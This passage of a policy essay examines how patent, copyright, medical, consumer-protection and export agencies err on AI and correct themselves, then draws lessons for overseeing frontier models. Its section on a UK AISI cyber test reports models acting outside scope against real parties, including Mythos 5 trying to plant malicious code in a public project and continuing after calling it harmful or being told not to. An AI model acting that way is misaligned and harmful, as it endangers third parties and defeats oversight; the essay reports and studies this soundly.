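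Any outsider could have applied to revoke the South African patent, but companies use that procedure when money is at stake. In March 2026, for example, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa ruled on a revocation application in a dispute between the University of California and the drug company Astellas on one side and sellers of a competing medicine on the other. Nobody else wants to make the food container covered by the South African patent, so no competitor had a financial reason to challenge it.

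Anyone could comment on the device exemptions and the SEC's definition, including people whom a finished rule would not have harmed enough to give them standing to sue, and critics found the main faults while the rules were still proposals. The inventorship test took effect without first going through public comment.

The asymmetry is mainly in whether a correction happens at all, and it does not extend to speed. The *Zarya* certificate was corrected faster than any other single decision in the table, slightly ahead of DeepMind's. Once its staff knew the facts, the Copyright Office could reopen its own decision without a court.

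The table can't show how common each kind of error is, because it contains only errors that somebody found and wrote about. Suppose an office decides 1,000 AI applications, wrongly grants 40 and wrongly refuses 10. Six of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and win, and journalists notice two of the wrongful grants. The public record then contains six wrongful refusals and two wrongful grants. A reader would conclude that the office is too strict, although it wrongly grants four times as many applications as it wrongly refuses.

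The grants in the table are also unusual because Kashtanova, Sahni and Thaler all publicised them, and Sahni and Thaler wanted test cases. Owners with something to hide would not have publicised their grants. The refusals are a selected group too, since they come from applicants who could afford to contest them.

### Do one-sided appeals make an agency lenient?

If only refusals lead to appeals, an agency that dislikes appeals may start granting too much. Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, developed this argument for the US Patent and Trademark Office:

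1. A refused applicant can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the court for patent appeals. When the office grants a patent, no party has lost, so nobody appeals.
2. Appeals and reversals cost the office money and reputation. It therefore grants anything the court might plausibly allow.
3. The refusals that reach the court mostly concern inventions at the edge of the law. The court upholds most of them, but it had reversed about 15% since 1982.
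4. Each reversal creates a precedent that slightly widens what is patentable, and the office then loosens its own standard to keep a safe distance.

Masur found similar one-sided appeals in disability benefits, immigration, tax and criminal acquittals. Unlike someone who wins a benefits claim, a patent owner gains rights against other private people and can sue strangers who had no part in the proceedings. *The PTO's Asymmetric Incentives* (Wasserman, 2011) also argues that the office's incentives push patent law to expand.

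*Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?* (Rai, 2011) made the main objection, showing that the patent office had often kept refusing applications after the court reversed it. The office lost an argument about patents on genes in 1993 and made it again two years later. It did the same over software and over how examiners may prove that an invention is obvious. Rai's explanation was that refusals can reduce the number of doubtful applications, and so the workload, and that other parts of government press the office to be stricter. The National Institutes of Health, for example, pushed for guidelines that let the office reject claims to gene fragments of unknown function. Ouellette (2011) added that Masur had underestimated the Supreme Court's role.

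Masur replied in *Inflation Indicators* that Rai's examples support the theory, because the court's reversals expanded the law in software and genetics. His reply explains well how the law grew, but it is weaker on the office's motives, since an agency that feared reversal would have stopped after losing once.

The AI cases mostly support Rai's view of officials' motives. In March 2025 the American patent board added a ground for rejecting DeepMind's claims that the examiner had not raised, which a tribunal trying to avoid appeals would be unlikely to do. British hearing officers refused all ten software applications that they decided on technical contribution in 2025. The American office did become more lenient, but because of a new director rather than a lost appeal. Masur's observation about who can appeal still holds for every decision in the table on a single case, whatever its effect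 on officials' incentives.

Direct evidence about leniency is scarce. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman complained that lawmakers were reforming the system with almost no compelling evidence that the office grants patents too readily. Their own quasi-experiment suggested that it does. Their explanation differed from Masur's. They argued that the office can never finally reject an application, because the applicant can file again, which gives an overburdened office an incentive to grant the patent.

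It is also unclear how much leniency matters. *The Value of Accuracy in the Patent System* points out that undeserved patents burden the public without giving it anything in return, while wrongful refusals weaken the incentive to invent, and that existing theory does not settle which is worse. A safety regulator may instead be too strict, because the public can name a device that injured people but not one that never reached the market. Harrison.ai makes roughly this complaint about the FDA.

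### Powers to reopen a decision

Masur's remedy was to let outsiders contest patents within the office and appeal if they lose. *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) reports that the office once had no way to correct a mistaken grant. Congress added a way to re-examine patents in 1980, and in 2011 it expanded one kind of outside challenge, *inter partes review*, and created another, *post-grant review*. From 2012 to 2024 the office's board found patents invalid at a steady rate of 42%, almost the same as the courts. Challengers choose patents that look weak, so the rate is a poor guide to patents in general, but it does show that outsiders expose many bad grants when they can challenge them cheaply.

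Such a route can narrow without any change in the statute. The director of the Patent Office decides whether to hear a challenge. In June 2025 the office turned away about 60% of petitions on discretionary grounds, before considering whether the patent was valid. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) reports that the share had fallen to 15% by September 2026 and credits challengers with adapting to the director's criteria. The share may also have fallen because many challengers had given up, since Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports that filings collapsed at the end of 2025. From 16 November 2026 the board's judges again assess the merits of petitions that pass the director's review. A separate proposal to change the rules on challenges was still awaiting a final decision a year after publication, *Innovation Alliance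 Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reported in October.

While the patent office was discouraging outside challenges, it was also telling examiners to be more generous about AI inventions. The two changes may have had separate motives, but together they make it more likely that an AI patent is wrongly granted and less likely that the error is found.

Copyright has much weaker procedures for correcting errors. Lauriat and Brauneis obtained the records of all 52,008 registrations that the US Copyright Office cancelled between January 1978 and June 2021, about one for every 450 registrations. Around 90% of the cancellations concerned unpaid fees, the wrong class of work or a mistake about whether the work had been published. Only 539, or about one for every 43,000 registrations, involved material that copyright does not protect, which was the problem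 with the pictures in *Zarya*.

A court ruling does not remove old errors from the register either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that the names and numbers in an ordinary telephone directory were not original enough for copyright. The Copyright Office stopped registering such listings but took no steps to cancel the registrations it had already made. The British patent office has likewise applied its correction to new applications and left in place software refusals that became final before February 2026.

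Lauriat and Brauneis also found that a registration usually stays in place even after a judge orders its owner to request cancellation. The registration no longer threatens the person who won the lawsuit, who has little reason to pay a lawyer to enforce the order. They recommend creating an official way for anyone to alert the Office to a doubtful registration, and passing laws that would let judges or an administrative tribunal order cancellation.

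Making decisions easy to reopen can cause new errors. In a case from the 1980s, a lawyer for one side in a copyright dispute met Copyright Office staff to complain about the other side's registrations. The Office examined the deposited copies of two of the six works and cancelled all six registrations. The owner sued, the Office reinstated them, and the judge ordered the Office to pay the owner's legal costs. A fair procedure has to give the owner notice and a chance to answer, as the Office did with Kashtanova. That took 116 of the 159 days, which seems reasonable.

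### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that all these agencies face. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change is needed. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

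The FDA could have restricted the mammography software with little disruption while few clinics had it, but no large study of its effects existed then. By the time the first one appeared, the software was close to routine and insurers were paying for each use. The Copyright Office, by contrast, decided its rule on prompts early, and newer image models soon weakened one of the rule's factual premises.

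But the dilemma explains only the errors in the table that came from facts nobody could have known. In the other cases, regulators did not have to wait for the knowledge they needed. The Canadian office did not need experience of AI to see a program's name in the author box, and anyone at the SEC could have tried the proposed definition on a spreadsheet. Even with mammography, a follow-up study like the one the FDA approved in 1999 could have supplied the knowledge earlier.

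Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The exemption notice happened to be one. FDA Law Blog explained that the health department could withdraw it immediately because it was still a proposal. But reversible decisions can also create uncertainty. British patent examiners applied opposite instructions on neural networks within eight months, and an inventor deciding whether to spend money on an application in that period could not rely on either.

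## What the record implies for agencies that oversee frontier systems

A *frontier system* is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Few agencies have formal power over such systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models before release but cannot compel a company to share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). American officials have used export and consumer protection laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

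The earlier cases suggest an argument about how such agencies should prepare:

1. An agency's first decision about a new technology tends to become the default for later ones.
2. The agency makes that decision largely on information from the company it oversees.
3. Correcting a mistake usually takes longer than releasing a new model.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harm that happens in the meantime.

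If all four premises hold, an agency should decide before its first case how it will discover and reverse a wrong decision. The argument extrapolates from patents, pictures and medical software to products whose failures might be much larger, and it relies on errors that somebody noticed. Each premise also has a serious objection.

### Objections to the four premises

Britain used its test for software patents from 2006 to 2026, but the US Patent and Trademark Office dropped its inventorship test after 21 months. Defaults seem to last mainly when nobody who can change them has a reason to revisit them. The first premise is therefore stronger for habits than for contested rulings.

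An agency can test a model itself, which counts against the second premise. A copyright examiner can't tell from a picture how the artist made it, but an evaluator can run a model thousands of times. Testers still need access. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The interruption lasted 17 days.

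The third premise compares how quickly regulators correct errors with how quickly developers release new models. The fastest correction among the twelve earlier cases took 91 days, and most took years. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5. Outside reviews can also fall behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

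A late correction is still useful if the decision concerns a general rule. The UK Supreme Court took more than three years to correct the Emotional Perception refusal, but its ruling will help software applicants for a long time. Late corrections are less useful for decisions about one model, such as an approval that rests on its test results.

The risk of irreversible harm depends largely on how a company releases its model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Restrictions can also do permanent damage. If a hospital loses access to a model that finds security flaws, and criminals then use one of those flaws to steal records, lifting the restriction won't undo the theft. The fourth premise therefore supports extra care with decisions that are hard to reverse, whether they allow or restrict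 a model, but it doesn't show that agencies should err on the side of refusal.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models and to online access unprecedented.

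Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It may have had little choice, because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily tell which customers are foreign nationals. The department first authorised release to specific trusted partners and then, on 30 June, relaxed the controls. By 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

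To judge whether the letter was an agency error, an outsider needs to know whether it was wrong on the facts, the procedure or the law on 12 June. The facts are not available to outsiders. The government did not publish the letter, and according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities".

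According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. If he was right, skipping the review was not a procedural error, but it did remove a chance to catch a mistake, as FDA staff did once they saw the health department's 2021 proposal.

No court ruled on whether export controls can cover access to a model in this way, so the law is also unsettled. Anthropic would have had limited options for challenging the decision in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review.

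The reversal is weak evidence of whether the letter was a mistake. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If officials had found a way around the models' safeguards and Anthropic closed it within two weeks, both the letter and its withdrawal were correct. If they had misread a test result and Anthropic's engineers pointed this out, the letter was a wrongful refusal. The public would have seen the same events in either case. The same officials were in charge throughout, which rules out new leadership as the explanation but leaves both of these possible.

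### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share frontier models with the government. Another article in Just Security notes that the order creates no mandatory licence, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

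The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary in name only. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, noting that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen the government cut off a competitor's models has good reason to volunteer. If that reading is right, an unexplained letter to one company already affects what other developers do by default.

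Officials have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass, and a published list of dangerous abilities could guide attackers. This is a reason to keep the contents of the tests secret, but not to hide who decides, how long a review may take or how a developer can contest the result.

### The British test that reached a real software project

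AISI's error is much better documented because the institute reported it. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven AI models try to break in and find a protected piece of data, for a total of 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the models open internet access, since a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

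In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm but acknowledged that several nearly succeeded.

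The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute notified GitHub, which hosts the project, contacted other affected parties, and published its report on 4 August.

In the report, AISI admits an error in how it ran a test, rather than in a decision about a company. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope.

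Experts disagreed about how serious the misjudgement was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, described the experiment to Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", but thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Open access can be defended as a way to measure what a model can really do, but leaving the models unwatched is harder to defend, because the activity went on for three days before anyone noticed.

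The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most testing after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The correction took about nine weeks, less time than any in the twelve earlier cases, and did not require a court.

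On 23 October AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, published separate investigations of the model's behaviour. Each would look better if the other was mainly at fault. They shared findings, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

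The AISI investigation also bears on how agencies test models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm anyone.

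After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not gave the correct answer, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested showed some such gap between answers and actions.

An agency that relies on a model's answers to direct questions could therefore repeat the FDA's mistake with mammography software by accepting a test that does not predict behaviour in use. Realistic simulations are difficult to use when a model recognises them. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because its reasoning too often identified the setting as simulated.

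### The Rytr order

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews from minimal input, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. In December 2024 Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

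Two Republican commissioners had dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chair. On 22 December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The FTC said in its announcement that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, this was the agency's first action under the plan's instruction to review all final FTC orders.

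The FTC stated officially that its complaint against Rytr was legally defective, so the order fits the definition of an admitted error. But the people who made the admission had opposed the case from the start or served an administration that wanted fewer such orders, and the reversal would almost certainly not have happened without the change of leadership. The dissenters made the legal criticism in 2024, so it does not depend on hindsight, but nobody tested it because Rytr had settled and later consented to the reversal. The original order is best classed as a disputed decision, and its withdrawal as a policy change accompanied by a legal argument.

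The dispute depended on whether the tool really had almost no legitimate use, and the agency could have investigated this by sampling what subscribers did with the text. It could have checked how many were writing honest reviews, like a diner who types "good pasta, slow service" and posts the polished result, and how many were writing fake ones, like a shop owner who generates 5,000 reviews from invented customers.

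The same question may return with larger companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands information, so it is too early to call this an error. But the agency is again relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. In the Rytr case, it declared that condemning a service because someone might misuse it is unlawful. To be consistent, it would need evidence that a developer misled its customers or that people were actually harmed.

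### Questions and reasons

The easiest precaution is to ask about AI on the application form. The US Copyright Office would have caught the AI-generated images in *Zarya of the Dawn* this way. But applicants in India, Canada and South Africa did name the AI program on their forms, so a question helps only if someone reads the answer or an automatic check stops the application.

For a frontier system, useful questions include whether the company will release the version it submitted, whether its staff already use the model, and whether training continued after the tests. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the amount of computing power used to train a model, though easy to measure, is suitable only as a first screen. A company could train a model with 90% of the threshold amount and improve it considerably with another 2%, and the model would still fall below the threshold. The main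 drawback of a form is that somebody has to revise its questions as they go out of date.

Published reasons would have exposed the South African error, if it was one, because an official explaining why DABUS could be the inventor would have had to notice the missing proof of title. In the June export case, outsiders could not judge the letter without published reasons. Writing reasons takes time, and in security cases publishing them may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

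AISI and Anthropic found a workable compromise for sharing the transcripts of the July test. A few researchers saw them in full, and a larger group saw redacted versions. The Commerce Department could similarly publish the legal basis for a restriction, the general kind of risk and the conditions for lifting it, and give the technical evidence to a congressional committee in private.

### Decisions that expire or reopen

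If the 1998 approval of ImageChecker had lasted only five years, the manufacturer would have had to return in 2003 with results from working clinics, about four years before university researchers published theirs. AISI could likewise have set its permission for internet access to expire with each new generation of models, which would have forced someone to reconsider it before testing Mythos 5.

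Renewing approvals takes a lot of staff time. Suppose an agency reviews 12 models a year, each review occupies a team for four weeks, and each model stays in use for 18 months. With permanent approvals, the agency needs 48 team-weeks a year, or about one team. If approvals last six months, every model needs two renewals, and the work triples to 144 team-weeks. An agency that can't hire two more teams will either let approvals for useful products lapse or renew them without checking the models. Renewing without checking is worse than having no expiry date, because the renewal looks like fresh evidence of safety. Requiring renewal only after a measured change in what the model can do would reduce the work, but the agency would then rely on the company to report the change.

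A *reopening clause* states in advance which new facts will make an agency review its decision. The FDA could have written that it would review ImageChecker if radiologists in ordinary clinics called back, say, two percentage points more healthy women. The Fenton team's 2007 finding of three points would then have triggered a review. In India, a clause in the law could have settled whether the Registrar had the power to withdraw the *Suryast* registration.

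A power to reopen decisions creates uncertainty for companies that have built a business on them, and the Rytr case shows how a new administration can use a general power of this kind. The AI Action Plan told the FTC to look for orders that burden innovation, which is a policy aim and not a new fact about any order. A narrow reopening clause protects both the agency and the company better. It might apply when someone fails to reproduce a safety test, when an incident exceeds a stated severity, or when there is proof that the company supplied false information.

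### Letting outsiders object

A right for outsiders to challenge decisions would have avoided the argument over standing that has delayed CIPPIC's case against the Canadian *Suryast* entry. That right is not enough on its own, since no one challenged the South African patent. The people with a stake in decisions about frontier systems are scattered. The maintainer whose project the AISI test reached had no part in planning the test, and foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no say in the letter.

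Full rights to sue would also attract competitors, who could delay a rival's model by three months, most of the time between two releases, with a challenge they expect to lose. A less burdensome alternative is a right to petition, with a written answer due by a fixed date. If the agency misses the date, the petition should count as refused and the petitioner should be able to go to court. Harrison.ai's petition to the FDA had the opposite default, under which a missed deadline counts as approval.

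### Evaluators inside the companies

Several earlier decisions relied on evidence that the companies had produced themselves, such as the forecast for Second Look and Upstart's comparison of its loan approvals. An outsider with access to the raw data might have asked different questions.

Developers have started to allow this kind of access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place in large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each limited to an agreed scope.

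The terms of Anthropic's outside reviews have improved quickly. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. For the review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything the company had removed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An agency with only Anthropic's report would not have known that an informed outsider doubted part of it.

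Giving an evaluator access can also expose mistakes before the evaluator writes anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting files for METR that August discovered transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

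The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's access, though. A statute gives bank examiners their access and the bank cannot edit what they read, whereas METR's access comes from a contract. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted version because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

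Embedded evaluators are a good source of information for an agency but a poor substitute for one, because they cannot order a change and may become reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access. A government could reduce both problems by giving its own staff the right to read the evaluators' unredacted reports in confidence.

### Incident reports that can be counted

A duty to report incidents would have helped with the Epic sepsis model, which each hospital had to assess on its own. But a count of incidents alone proves little, as the health department's 2021 attempt to exempt medical software showed. Companies reporting incidents with frontier systems should therefore state how many runs or users they examined and how they searched for incidents.

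AISI's report meets this standard. Readers can work out from it that Mythos 5 went outside the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and can see that the institute checked all 122 runs. These rates need careful reading, because the models ran under unusual conditions and the 3% comes from a single GPT run, but they are more informative than a count of ten incidents across two models would have been.

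Relying on voluntary disclosure mostly penalizes honest companies. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and will look more dangerous in the press. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, and by October the FTC had confirmed its investigation. Whether or not the two are connected, other developers could conclude that disclosure leads to subpoenas. An agency can counter this by requiring every developer to report, punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and publishing how thoroughly each company searched along with what it found.
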